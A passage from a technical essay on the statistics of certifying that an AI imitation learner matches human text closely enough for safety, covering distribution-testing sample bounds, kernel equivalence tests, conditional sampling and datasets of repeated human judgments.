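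The assessor can allow a little tolerance without collecting more samples. For n = 50,000 and ε₂ = 0.01, ε₁ can be about 0.0007 before the second term matters, which is 15 times what earlier methods allowed without extra samples. To accept every imitator within 0.005, the assessor would need between 12 million and 125 million human answers instead of about 2 million. Canonne and colleagues designed their tester to reach the best tolerance it can with the samples available, so the user doesn't have to choose ε₁.

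### One token and one reply

The value of n is 50,000 for a single next-token choice and 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, for a reply of 1,000 tokens. The table omits constant factors.

| Illustrative test at total variation 0.01 | One next token | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2.2 million | 10^2353 |
| Closeness | 2.2 million | 10^3135 |
| Tolerant identity, accepting up to 0.005 | 12 to 125 million | at least 10^4698 |

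For one token, identity and closeness testing need the same number of human answers when ε is below about 0.067, because √n/ε² is then the larger term. Knowing the imitator's probabilities saves human answers only at larger distances. At ε = 0.2, identity testing takes about 5,600 answers and closeness testing about 11,600. An assessor who doesn't know the probabilities can get the same saving by sampling the imitator more. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) proves that with about n extra imitator samples, the human sample can shrink to the size that identity testing needs.

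They also show that a test can reach high confidence with fewer samples than majority voting needs. Reducing the error probability to one in a million by voting multiplies the sample size by about log(10⁶) = 13.8. In the best closeness test, the term √n/ε² grows only by the square root of that factor, or about 3.7.

The 2.2 million answers must all continue the same context, but the assessor has only a million replies, and hardly any two of them share a context after the first few words. A distance of 0.01 per token is also far too loose. The distance for a whole reply is at most the sum of the average distances at its tokens, so guaranteeing 10⁻⁶ per reply this way requires showing an average of 10⁻⁹ per token. That would take about 2 × 10²⁰ answers to one context, or 28 billion from every person alive.

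The whole-reply figures are worst cases over all imitators, and most of the 10^4699 token sequences are gibberish that a good imitator practically never writes. Canonne and colleagues also give a version of their result that depends on the known distribution, here the imitator's, instead of n. If the imitator spread its probability evenly over e^2500 replies, in line with its log loss of 2,500 nats, identity testing at 0.01 would take about 10^547 human replies. That number has about 1,800 fewer zeros than the worst case, but it is still far too many replies to collect.

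*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) applies a practical version of identity testing to text of this kind. Its tool, Anubis, tests whether a collection of computer programs comes mostly from a particular language model. Anubis sorts the programs into buckets by the probability that the model gives them, compares the number in each bucket with the number expected from the model's own output, and then looks for differences within buckets. With about 2,000 samples, it separated several coding models well when the two cases it had to distinguish were far enough apart, for example when either at least 85% or at most 15% of the programs came from the model. An assessor could use the same method to find a large divergence, but its success at such coarse distinctions is little evidence that it could detect differences of one in a million.

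Other papers restrict the distributions. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) tests distributions over strings of any length by ignoring the long, improbable ones, but the work required still grows with the number of strings that remain. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) approximates a one-layer transformer, the simplest form of the network behind language models, by a weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. The construction needs a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of length two alone need 2.5 billion rows.

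### Which distances can be tested

Daskalakis and colleagues study the same question for other distances. In the table, the tester must reject when the total variation or Hellinger distance is large, and the rows differ in what it must accept. The n/log n entries assume that ε is constant.

| The tester must accept when | Imitator's probabilities known | Only samples from both |
|---|---|---|
| The distributions are equal | √n/ε² | max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √n/ε²) for total variation; min(n^(3/4)/ε², n^(2/3)/ε^(8/3)) for Hellinger |
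| The chi-squared divergence is small | √n/ε² | n/log n |
| The KL, Hellinger or total variation distance is small | n/log n | n/log n |

If the tester has to reject whenever the KL divergence is large, no number of samples is enough, even if it only has to accept exact equality. This is because humans may very rarely choose something to which the imitator gives zero probability, the same problem that ruled out distribution-free upper limits on forward KL. If they do so with probability δ, noticing it takes about 1/δ samples, and δ can be arbitrarily small. Daskalakis and colleagues note that if the imitator gives all n outcomes the same probability, on the order of √n samples are enough to detect a KL divergence above a fixed constant.

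A test can be made to accept whenever KL is small, but it needs many samples. The fast identity tester measures chi-squared divergence, which can be large even when KL is small. For example, the population with one favourite token has a KL of only 0.023 nats from the imitator but a chi-squared divergence of 1.25. The tester can therefore guarantee acceptance when chi-squared is small, but not whenever KL is small. If the assessor has only samples from the imitator, even tolerance in chi-squared requires on the order of n/log n samples, because the imitator's probabilities q, which appear in the denominator of chi-squared, are unknown.

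KL is therefore a poor choice for this kind of test, both as the distance to accept and as the distance to reject. The illustrative assessor doesn't need KL, since a total variation distance below 10⁻⁶ is enough to limit the probability of the harmful reply. Testing total variation instead would require only a finite number of samples, but still far too many.

### A minimum that doesn't depend on n

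Large n is not the only obstacle. Suppose the assessor somehow knew that humans follow one of two fully specified distributions and only had to find out which. Let H² be the squared Hellinger distance between the two for a single reply. For m independent replies, the squared distance is at most mH², because 1 − H²/2 multiplies across observations. Total variation is never larger than the Hellinger distance, so it is at most √m H. For the two error probabilities to add up to 0.1 or less, total variation over the whole sample must reach 0.9, which requires

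m ≥ 0.81/H²

The required number of samples depends on the probabilities being compared, as well as the distance between them. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes at least 8,100 flips by this formula. Telling a 1% chance of heads from a 2% chance takes at least 465, although the total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

In the illustrative example, one candidate could be the imitator's own distribution, which produces a harmful reply once in a million, and the other could be the same distribution without that reply. H² is then about 10⁻⁶, so the formula gives a minimum of 810,000 human replies. The exact number needed is 2.3 million, because only a harmful reply can distinguish the candidates. The assessor's million replies are therefore too few, even if everything else about people is assumed to be known.

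### Kernel tests of equivalence

The number of samples needed to estimate maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not depend on n. With a kernel that is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, MMD is the ℓ₂ distance, √Σ(p − q)², which a tester can estimate to within ε from about 1/ε² samples, however many outcomes there are. An assessor can therefore set a margin θ for MMD and run an equivalence test on whole replies.

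Liu and Gandy developed tests for showing that two distributions are similar. The hypothesis to reject is that their MMD is at least θ. In the version based on a normal approximation, the assessor estimates the squared MMD, subtracts θ², and divides by the estimated standard error. If the result is below −1.64, the imitator passes at an error rate of 5%. This version extends an earlier test by Chen and colleagues to samples of unequal size.

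The other version uses the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the existing ones to see how much a result varies. MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so the true distance is at most

MMD between the two samples + MMD from the human sample to all humans + MMD from the imitator sample to the imitator

The assessor can compute the first term and use resampling to estimate how large the other two could plausibly be together. The imitator passes if the first term plus this estimate is below θ.

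Liu and Gandy prove that for both versions, the probability of wrongly passing a given imitator approaches a limit of at most 5% as the samples grow. The proof treats each pair of distributions separately and doesn't give a sample size that is large enough for every pair, so an assessor with a million replies can't be sure that the 5% bound applies.

This matters for the normal version in experiments. Liu and Gandy first compared two bell curves with slightly different means. They used the kernel Stein discrepancy, a related distance that needs a formula for the model's probability density instead of samples from the model. When the true distance equalled the margin, the normal version passed the model more than 5% of the time, especially when the margin was small, because the estimate no longer follows a bell curve when the true distance is close to zero. The bootstrap version stayed within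 the 5% limit but had less power.

The results were the same when MMD was used to compare handwritten images of the digit 1 with mixtures of 1s and 3s. The normal version again passed too many mixtures that it should have failed, and the bootstrap version did not. When the two distributions were identical, the bootstrap version passed them almost every time. Each experiment had 100 repetitions, so a measured error rate could easily be four percentage points off. The normal version is least reliable at small margins, which are the ones a safety assessor would want.

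Choosing the margin θ is the hardest part. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which a perfect copy would pass the test with, say, 80% probability. This guarantees a usable test, but it ties the margin to the amount of data. An assessor with 10,000 replies would get a margin about ten times as wide as one with a million, and could relax the safety standard by collecting fewer replies. The margin should instead be based on how much harm one is willing to risk.

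With a million replies of each kind and a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the bootstrap version can reliably pass a perfect imitator only if the margin is roughly 0.003 or more. An imitator that writes the harmful reply once in 1,000 replies, and otherwise copies humans perfectly, has an MMD of at most 0.0014, so it is within the margin even though its rate of harm is 1,000 times the permitted rate.

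A small MMD margin doesn't limit KL at all. If humans write some reply once in a billion times and the imitator never does, but otherwise matches them, the MMD is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ and the forward KL is infinite. Total variation can also reach its maximum of 1 while the MMD is small. If humans choose evenly among 10¹⁴ replies and the imitator among 10¹⁴ different ones, the total variation is 1, but the MMD with the kernel for identical replies is only 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Daskalakis and colleagues bound total variation by ½√n times the ℓ₂ distance, where n is the number of possible replies. Guaranteeing a total variation below 0.01 for whole replies with this bound would require an ℓ₂ margin of about 10^−2351.

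### Asking people to continue a chosen beginning

All these limits assume that the assessor passively collects complete replies. But the assessor can also show people the beginnings of replies and ask them to continue each one. Theorists call this prefix-conditional sampling. The assessor picks any beginning and receives a continuation drawn with the right probabilities for that beginning.

This lets the assessor estimate the probability that humans write one particular reply, which is infeasible with plain samples. That probability is a product of conditional probabilities, and the assessor can estimate each one by asking many people to continue from the corresponding point in the reply. Suppose the reply consists of n binary choices (from here on, n is this length, not the number of possible replies). For the product to be accurate to within a fraction ε, each factor needs an accuracy of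 about ε/√n. This takes on the order of n/ε² answers per factor when both options are reasonably common, or n²/ε² in total.

*Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2026) proves that this number is enough and that no method of estimating these probabilities from such answers can do fundamentally better. A 2025 algorithm by Kumar, Meel and Pote needed on the order of n³/ε² answers. Adar's guarantee does not cover a small share of replies, such as those that include a very improbable choice.

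Once the assessor has estimates of the human probability p(x), the total variation distance follows from

TV = average over human replies x of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x))

The assessor can get q(x) exactly from the imitator. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so about 1/ε² replies are enough to estimate the average to within ε. Because the result estimates the distance instead of only testing for equality, the assessor can allow for a small difference without collecting more replies.

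If each token takes 16 binary digits, an illustrative reply has 16,000 of them. A person can't continue from the middle of a token, so a real study would have to work with whole tokens. Ignoring constants, estimating the reply's human probability to within 1% takes about 2.6 × 10¹² answers, and repeating this for 10,000 replies takes 2.6 × 10¹⁶. That is far fewer than the 10^2353 replies that identity testing needs, but eight billion people giving 100 answers a day would still need 88 years. An accuracy of 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.01 would take about 10¹⁶ times as many answers.

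Adar's algorithm can also generate text. It builds a copy of the human distribution piece by piece, as the text requires, and the copy's expected reverse KL from the humans is on the order of ε². It needs no assumption about candidate models. In principle this is an imitator with a proven divergence, but a reverse KL of 10⁻⁶ would require roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁴ human answers per reply.

Nearly all of these samples are needed because the human probabilities are unknown. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies testers that can look up the exact probability of any outcome in both distributions. Tolerant testing then takes on the order of 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)² samples, whatever the number of outcomes, so about 40,000 would be enough to separate distances of 0.005 and 0.01. Such lookups exist for fixed collections of text. The paper mentions that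 Google has published both a model of five-word sequences in English and the texts behind it. But no one can look up the probability that a living population will write a given reply.

They also list results for a more flexible question, in which the tester names any set of outcomes and receives a sample restricted to that set. Identity testing then takes about 1/ε⁴ samples, or 100 million at a distance of 0.01, again regardless of the number of outcomes. For an assessor, this could mean showing someone two complete replies and asking which they would have written. If one reply is a thousand times as probable as the other, people would have to choose it a thousand times as often. There is little reason to expect that from people comparing two texts they would not have written.

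Continuing a text is a more natural task, but the theory's assumptions are still hard to meet. The answers must be independent, which is difficult if the demonstrator is a single person who remembers earlier questions. If the demonstrator is a population, the continuation should come from the kind of person who would have written that beginning. A volunteer who takes over halfway has different knowledge, opinions and habits from the original writer. The assessor would then be estimating how people continue other people's texts, and an imitator that perfectly matches individual writers could appear to diverge.

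The theory also does not cover what the imitator does once it has made a choice no human would make. Humans have zero probability of reaching that point, so the conditional probability of what they would do next is undefined. People will continue from there if asked, but their answers are not part of the distribution the imitator was supposed to match.

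## Collecting many human answers to the same question

Ordinary text contains only one continuation of most contexts, so it doesn't show what else people might have written there. To find out, an assessor can ask many people the same question and compare the share who give each answer with the probability the imitator assigns to it. If 50 out of 100 people would reply to an email, 30 would delete it and 20 would forward it, those shares directly estimate the human distribution for that email.

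### Datasets with many answers per question

The largest collection for language is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Most of its questions are natural language inference (NLI) problems, in which people read a context and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers picked 3,113 NLI questions on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new answers to each. In one of them, a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people called the statement definitely correct and 50 chose "neither". The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 1,532 questions that ask which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

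Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built CIFAR-10H, a similar dataset of images, for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They had 2,571 people sort 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, deer and ship. In the Provo Corpus, about 40 people supplied a next word for each of 2,687 beginnings of short passages.

Two newer collections cover more subjective judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning with Disagreements competition, which uses four datasets. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCOPA, in which participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event is to follow from another, such as crops perishing after a drought.

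| Dataset | What people decide | Questions | Answers to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | One of three labels, or one of two explanations | 4,645 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10H | One of ten categories for an image | 10,000 | About 51 |
| Provo Corpus | The next word | 2,687 | About 40 |
| LeWiDi-2025, irony | Ironic or not, in nine languages | 18,778 | About 5 |
| LeWiDi-2025, sarcasm | A rating from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
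| LeWiDi-2025, paraphrase | A rating from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| LeWiDi-2025, NLI | One or more of three labels | 500 | About 4 |
| ProbCOPA | A rating from 0 to 100 | 210 | 25 to 30 |

### The error from asking too few people

Let p̂(x) be the share of n people who chose option x. Putting these shares into the entropy formula gives the plug-in estimate of the human entropy, which splits into two parts:

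H(p̂) = −Σ p̂(x) log p(x) − KL(p̂‖p)

The shares are right on average, so the first part averages to the true entropy H(p). The estimate is therefore too low by the average of KL(p̂‖p). With enough people, this divergence is close to ½ Σ (p̂ − p)²/p. The squared error of a share averages p(1 − p)/n, so with m options the whole sum averages

½ Σ (1 − p(x))/n = (m − 1)/(2n)

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives this derivation in full. The same error affects the measured divergence, KL(p̂‖q). Even if the imitator is perfect, so that q = p, this divergence averages (m − 1)/(2n) instead of zero.

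With three labels, the formula reduces to 1/n:

| People asked | Entropy too low by, and spurious KL, in nats | Compared with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 200,000 times as large |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 times as large |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | Equal |

The formula is only a rough guide with five people. For the erratic person with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the exact shortfall is 0.24 nats. Adding more questions doesn't average out the error, because it has the same sign every time.

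The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2n) to the entropy estimate, and the assessor can subtract the same amount from the measured divergence. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a small language model on ChaosNLI answers. The model's divergence from the answers of 100 people was 0.136 nats per question, but in a separate test against only 20 people it was 0.171. ChaosNLI questions have three possible answers, so the correction is 1/n. Subtracting it gives 0.126 and 0.121, so sampling error explains most of the difference.

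The correction is less useful for a single question. With three labels, the spurious divergence varies about as much as its average, so a perfect imitator's corrected divergence is often negative and sometimes well above zero. One million answers are therefore too few to certify 10⁻⁶ nats for a single question. The ten million suggested earlier for the email example is more realistic.

The Miller–Madow correction also assumes that people choose every option reasonably often. An image in CIFAR-10H has ten possible labels, but the original label describes the human answers well for more than 80% of the images, according to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021). A typical classifier's divergence from these answers is about 0.15 nats. Counting only two labels gives a correction of 0.01 nats. Counting all ten gives 0.09 nats, which removes more than half of the divergence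 and would make the imitator look closer to people than it is.

The number of possible options can also be far too large for the correction to be useful. For 40 people choosing the next of 50,000 tokens, the correction is 625 nats, although no distribution over 50,000 tokens has an entropy above 10.8 nats. One common remedy, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) explains, is to count only the options that occurred in the sample, but then the correction can never exceed half a nat. If the million human replies were all different, it would raise the estimate from 13.8 to 14.3 nats, when the true entropy may be close to 2,500.

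In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the correction failed where the data were sparse. It changed the average estimate of mutual information, which can't be negative, from 2.6 bits to −1.2 bits. An impossible value makes the failure obvious, but some more sophisticated corrections failed in the same tests without producing one.

### How closely models match the human answers

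None of the models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 came close to matching the distribution of human answers. On the part of ChaosNLI drawn from the MNLI dataset, the best model had a divergence of 0.67 nats. Giving all three labels equal probability would have produced a lower divergence, 0.36. The developers had trained these models to pick the most popular label, which rewards overconfidence.

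Training on the full distribution of answers instead of the majority label reduced the divergence of Kohli's model from 0.226 to 0.136 nats. Ten answers per training question were enough for about 91% of the improvement. Measurement needs more than ten, because the spurious divergence from ten people would be 0.1 nats, nearly as large as the divergence of Kohli's best model. On a second dataset, in which at least 58 people judged whether each conversation was safe, training on the distributions reduced the divergence from 0.323 to 0.054 nats. About 0.008 nats of the remaining divergence is sampling error.

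Chatbots do worse, as expected, because post-training has moved them away from imitation. Kamath and colleagues asked eight reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 30 ratings of each ProbCOPA item. The models agreed with people on likely and unlikely events but rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than the human ones on every item. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, often produced endless gibberish before the ratings became as varied as people's. Pooling all the models' answers brought them closer to the original participants' answers, but a new group of people was closer still.

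The effect of reasoning is less clear. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three parts of ChaosNLI before and after writing out their reasoning. The distance from the human distribution fell in 19 of 21 cases, mostly by a little. The researchers then gave each model the reasoning written by the other models. On the MNLI questions, the reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in which answer ranked first, but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that reasoning trained on problems with checkable answers made predictions of disagreement worse where people disagreed most, an effect that an average over all questions could hide.

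In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared the next-word predictions of three older models with the Provo answers. The average total variation distance was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT. They suspected that models do poorly because their training data rarely contain several continuations of the same text. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested this in *Learning to vary*. A version of Mistral-7B started at a distance of 0.812. Training it on the original passages, with one continuation each, left it at 0.805, while training it on all the human answers reduced it to 0.499.

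Two halves of the human answers in that study were 0.443 apart, but chance alone can produce a gap that large. If people chose evenly among 20 words, two groups of 20 would differ by about 0.51 through chance, and two groups of 40 by about 0.38. Groot and colleagues compared 40 model answers with all of the human answers, but compared only half of the human answers with the other half. Because larger samples differ less by chance, a perfect imitator should score below 0.443. The fine-tuned model is therefore further from the human answers than the comparison suggests.

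The same problem affects competition scores. In the LeWiDi irony task, the best system's average distance from the human answers, summed over the two labels, was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for always predicting the most common distribution. If people are evenly divided and only five of them answer, even a perfect imitator would have an average distance of 0.375.

### Two answers per question

An assessor who mainly wants to know the average error over many questions can do with two answers to each. Pick one option, let p be the human probability of choosing it and q the imitator's. Let Y₁ be 1 if the first person chooses the option and 0 otherwise, and define Y₂ in the same way for the second person. Then compute

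(Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q)

Given the question, the two answers are independent, so the average of the product (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) is the product of the averages, (p − q)². With a single answer, one could only compute (Y₁ − q)², which averages (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The extra term is the human's unpredictability, which is unknown and causes the same problem as the entropy in the log loss. Using a second answer removes this term.

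Adding up the products for all the options gives

D = [1 if the two people agree, otherwise 0] − q(first answer) − q(second answer) + Σ q(x)²

The average of D over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the average squared distance, Σ (p − q)², regardless of the number of options.

Suppose an imitator predicts that each email has a 50% chance of getting a reply. People reply to half of the emails 90% of the time and to the other half 10% of the time. If the assessor collects one answer per email, they count replies to half of the emails and find nothing wrong. If they collect two answers per email, the two agree 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitator were right. D averages 0.82 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.32, which is the correct squared distance.

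Agreement alone would be a bad measure of imitation. If people split 62%, 25% and 13% among three labels, two randomly chosen people agree 46% of the time. A system that always picks the most popular label agrees with a random person 62% of the time, so it would score higher than a person. The last term of D corrects this by penalising the system for too little variety in its answers.

The standard error is the standard deviation of D across questions, divided by the square root of the number of questions. For a perfect imitator, the standard deviation is 0.5 if people are evenly divided between two options, and 0.45 for the erratic person's three options. With a million questions, the standard error is about 0.0005. With two options, this is small enough to conclude that the imitator's probabilities are typically within about two percentage points of the human ones. If the same people answer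 many of the questions, the assessor has to allow for this, as with repeated replies in the log loss.

The assessor could instead collect the same two million answers by putting each of 20,000 questions to 100 people, and use all the pairs. For a perfect imitator, the standard error would be ten times smaller. But the test would cover only 20,000 questions, so it would probably miss a failure that occurs on one question in 100,000.

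A small squared distance doesn't imply a small KL divergence. If people choose an option 50% of the time and the imitator gives it 51%, the squared error for that option is 0.0001 and the divergence is 0.0002 nats. If people choose it 1% of the time and the imitator gives it one chance in ten million, the squared error is again 0.0001, but the divergence is 0.105 nats. The squared distance does, however, give a lower limit. It is never more than twice the square of the total variation distance, so by Pinsker's inequality

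KL(p‖q) ≥ Σ (p − q)²

In the example with the 50% predictions, the limit is 0.32 nats and the true average divergence is 0.37. An assessor can therefore prove that an imitator fails without a better model to compare it with.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs of human answers to make a model estimate its own error. They train it to predict two people's answers to the same question, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second. If the model has already learned the distribution of human answers to that question, the first answer doesn't change its prediction of the second, so a change shows that it was missing information about the question.

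The imitator that predicts a 50% chance of replying to every email would learn that after one person replies, another replies 82% of the time. The estimated squared error for an answer y is

q(y) × [q(second answer is y, given that the first was y) − q(y)]

which is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 here. This is correct, since the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 away from the prediction. The theorem requires the model to be calibrated on pairs, which means that whenever it makes a given prediction about pairs, those pairs occur with the predicted frequency.

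A second result of Johnson and colleagues concerns replies that humans would never give. They define the model's confidence in an answer as

C(y) = q(y) / q(second answer is y, given that the first was y)

and prove that the probability of producing an answer that humans never give is at most 1 minus the average of C. The proof treats the human probability of y as an unknown quantity with average q(y). The pair predictions give the average of its square. For any quantity that is never negative, the chance that it is above zero is at least the square of its average divided by the average of its square, and here that ratio is C.

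This is very close to what the safety requirement specifies. But meeting the requirement would take an average C of at least 0.999999, and the model would have to be calibrated accurately enough for the last digit to be meaningful.

On CIFAR-10H, the better of two pair-trained models predicted an average squared error of 0.054, summed over the labels, and the measured error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks, which estimates its error from how much the networks disagree, predicted 0.014 when its error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the ensemble still predicted 0.014, but its error rose to 0.148. The networks shared most of their mistakes, which supports Hubinger's objection to asking for help only when several networks disagree.

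Johnson and colleagues also tested sequences. One model answered requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with short statements. The share of false statements was usually within the limit C implied. But C was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. For a few malformed statements, it was around 10,000. In another test, a model imitated an expert who crossed a frozen lake and could see where the ice was unsafe. When the model couldn't see the unsafe patch, it was able to reject risky shortcuts and go around the lake.

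For questions with two possible answers, a held-out set of pairs can replace the calibration assumption. The method divides each product (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) by the squared error the model predicted, calculates an upper confidence limit for the average ratio, and multiplies all the predicted errors by that limit. This gives valid error limits for most questions without any assumption about how people answer, but the limits are wide. In an example with a million pairs, the researchers treated every predicted error as at least 0.02². If the confidence limit is 1, the human probability is guaranteed to be within nine percentage points of the prediction for 95% of questions.

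### Disagreement, ambiguity and mistakes

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that much of the variation between annotators is genuine, because people disagree, judge subjectively, or face questions with several plausible answers. Researchers had long treated this variation as noise to be removed. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether it was genuine by asking 50 people to rate each inference in a set on a graded scale. Nie and colleagues report that the disagreements were reproducible.

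In a similar check on ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues had a new group of 100 people answer 200 questions from each part of the dataset. They compared the two groups' answers using Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure related to KL. The average distance was 0.061 and 0.070 on the two parts with three labels, where sampling error alone would produce about 0.063. On the part with two labels it was 0.042, where sampling error would produce about 0.040. There is therefore little sign that the two groups differed. Carelessness alone is also unlikely to explain the variation in answers, since people split 50 to 50 on some questions and 93 to 7 on others.

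However, some of the variation is carelessness. To find inattentive workers, Nie and colleagues mixed in questions on which more than 95% of people agree, and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. The remaining workers' accuracy levelled off at around 92%, so when 7 out of 100 people choose an unusual label, all seven may have made a mistake. Response times in ProbCOPA suggest that carelessness doesn't explain all of the variation, since people took somewhat longer on the items they disagreed about more.

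VariErr, the source of the NLI questions in LeWiDi-2025, separates mistakes from real differences in two steps. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label, then judged whether each label-reason pair was valid. A label that nobody judged valid in the second step is probably an error.

Whether to remove such errors depends on the safety argument. If the argument is that the imitator is as safe as ordinary people, their slips are part of the behaviour it should match, and an imitator that never slips diverges from them. Filtering out careless answers means comparing the imitator with careful people instead, and a faithful imitator of ordinary people may then fail the test.

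People also vary from one day to the next. To measure this, the assessor can put the same question to the same person twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answer. Let pᵢ be person i's own probability of choosing an option. If both answers in a pair come from the same person, (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) averages

(average of pᵢ − q)² + variance of pᵢ between people

If the answers come from different people, only the first term remains. The difference between the two estimates shows how much of the variation is between people. None of the datasets in the table is designed for this comparison, because each person normally answers a question only once.

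### A crowd or a person as the demonstrator

The distribution of human answers to a question depends on who is asked and how. Ilia and Aziz assume that all the answers to a question come from one distribution and acknowledge that this is hard to verify. In ChaosNLI, 40% of the workers who tried the NLI qualification test failed it, so the dataset describes only the people who passed.

Kamath and colleagues repeated 30 of their items twice, each time with new participants and the second time with slightly different wding, and found no statistically significant differences. However, with about 30 people in each group, their test can only detect large differences. To be significant, the shares of two groups rating an item below some point on the scale would have to differ by about 36 percentage points. The average ratings of the items correlated at 0.97 or more, which is reassuring.

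Matching a population is also different from matching any of its members. Suppose half of a company's employees always reply to a certain kind of email and the other half always delete it. A perfect imitator of the employees gives each action a probability of 50%. But every employee is completely predictable, and the imitator's divergence from each of them is log 2 = 0.69 nats. In general,

entropy of the crowd = average entropy of its members + average KL(member‖crowd)

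so even a perfect imitator of a crowd diverges from its members by as much as they differ from one another. There is a limit to how far, though. In a crowd of N people with equal weight, everything a member does has at least 1/N of that member's probability under the crowd, and KL(member‖crowd) is therefore at most log N. For 10,000 people this is 9.2 nats, and for everyone alive it is about 23, even over a whole reply.

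These divergences are much larger than 10⁻⁶ nats, and they matter for safety. Suppose one person in 1,000 writes a harmful reply once in 1,000 replies, and the others never do. A perfect imitator of the crowd writes a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁶, while a perfect imitator of almost any single member never writes one. The crowd's imitator is as safe as a person picked at random for each reply, which is not how companies normally hire. An argument that relies on a particular person's good character therefore needs that person as the demonstrator, and other people's answers can't substitute for repeated answers from that person.

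LeWiDi-2025 had separate tasks for predicting the crowd's answers and predicting each annotator's answers. For irony, with 506 annotators, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% for a baseline that always guessed the most common label. For NLI, with only four annotators, who had explained their choices, the best system's error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the same baseline. The three top-ranked teams built their crowd predictions from their predictions of individuals. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well the systems would predict annotators they hadn't seen before.

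### From single answers to 1,000-token replies

Neither method works directly on whole replies. Two people will almost never write the same 1,000 tokens, so both D and the MMD with the kernel for identical replies would be about zero for any imitator, good or bad, that spreads its probability over many replies.

The assessor could ask 100 people to reply to the same message and reduce each reply, including the imitator's, to a label such as whether it refuses a request. This gives a sound comparison of how often people and the imitator refuse, but it doesn't compare anything else about their replies. Ilia and Aziz tried something similar for single words, grouping them by grammatical category or meaning, and found that the models still differed from people more than two groups of people differed from each other.

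Asking people for the next token at random points in human replies works better, because the chain rule connects these answers to the whole reply. Suppose the assessor picks one random position in each of the million replies and asks two volunteers to give the next token. The average of D, multiplied by 1,000, is a lower limit on the divergence per reply. If the imitator differs from people at every token as much as it differed from the erratic person, D averages 0.02 and the limit is 20 nats, with a standard error of about 0.5 nats. The true divergence is 25 nats. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten answers, and at that rate the two million answers would cost at most $100,000.

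The original writer's next token can't replace a volunteer's answer, because the writer knew where the text was going. The earlier caveat about volunteers also applies, since they would be continuing somebody else's text.

Showing that the divergence is small is still impractical. The tolerance is an average of 10⁻⁹ nats per token. Even if people chose among only three tokens at some point in a reply, reducing the spurious divergence to that level would take a billion answers at that point. If they chose among all 50,000 tokens, it would take 25 trillion. Pairs avoid this bias, but reducing the standard error of D to 10⁻⁹ would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ of them, and a small squared distance would still not limit the KL divergence.

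Separate questions also can't show whether an imitator's answers are consistent with each other. An imitator could match the crowd on every question by answering each one as a different member would. Nobody would notice this in a survey of unrelated questions, but a 1,000-token reply written this way would change opinions and style from one sentence to the next. Asking volunteers to continue a partly written reply partly solves this. They see everything written so far and can carry on in the same voice, so an imitator that ignores the earlier text will differ from them.

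## When good log loss and human-like output come apart

Log loss measures how well an imitator predicts text that humans wrote. When the imitator is in use, it continues its own text, so it can have a good log loss and still write badly. It can also write well despite a terrible log loss.

### A good predictor that writes noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a simple example. Before each reply, a mixed model chooses at random between a perfect imitator, with probability 1%, and a source of noise, with probability 99%. If p(x) is the human probability of a reply x, the mixed model gives x a probability of at least 0.01 p(x), so

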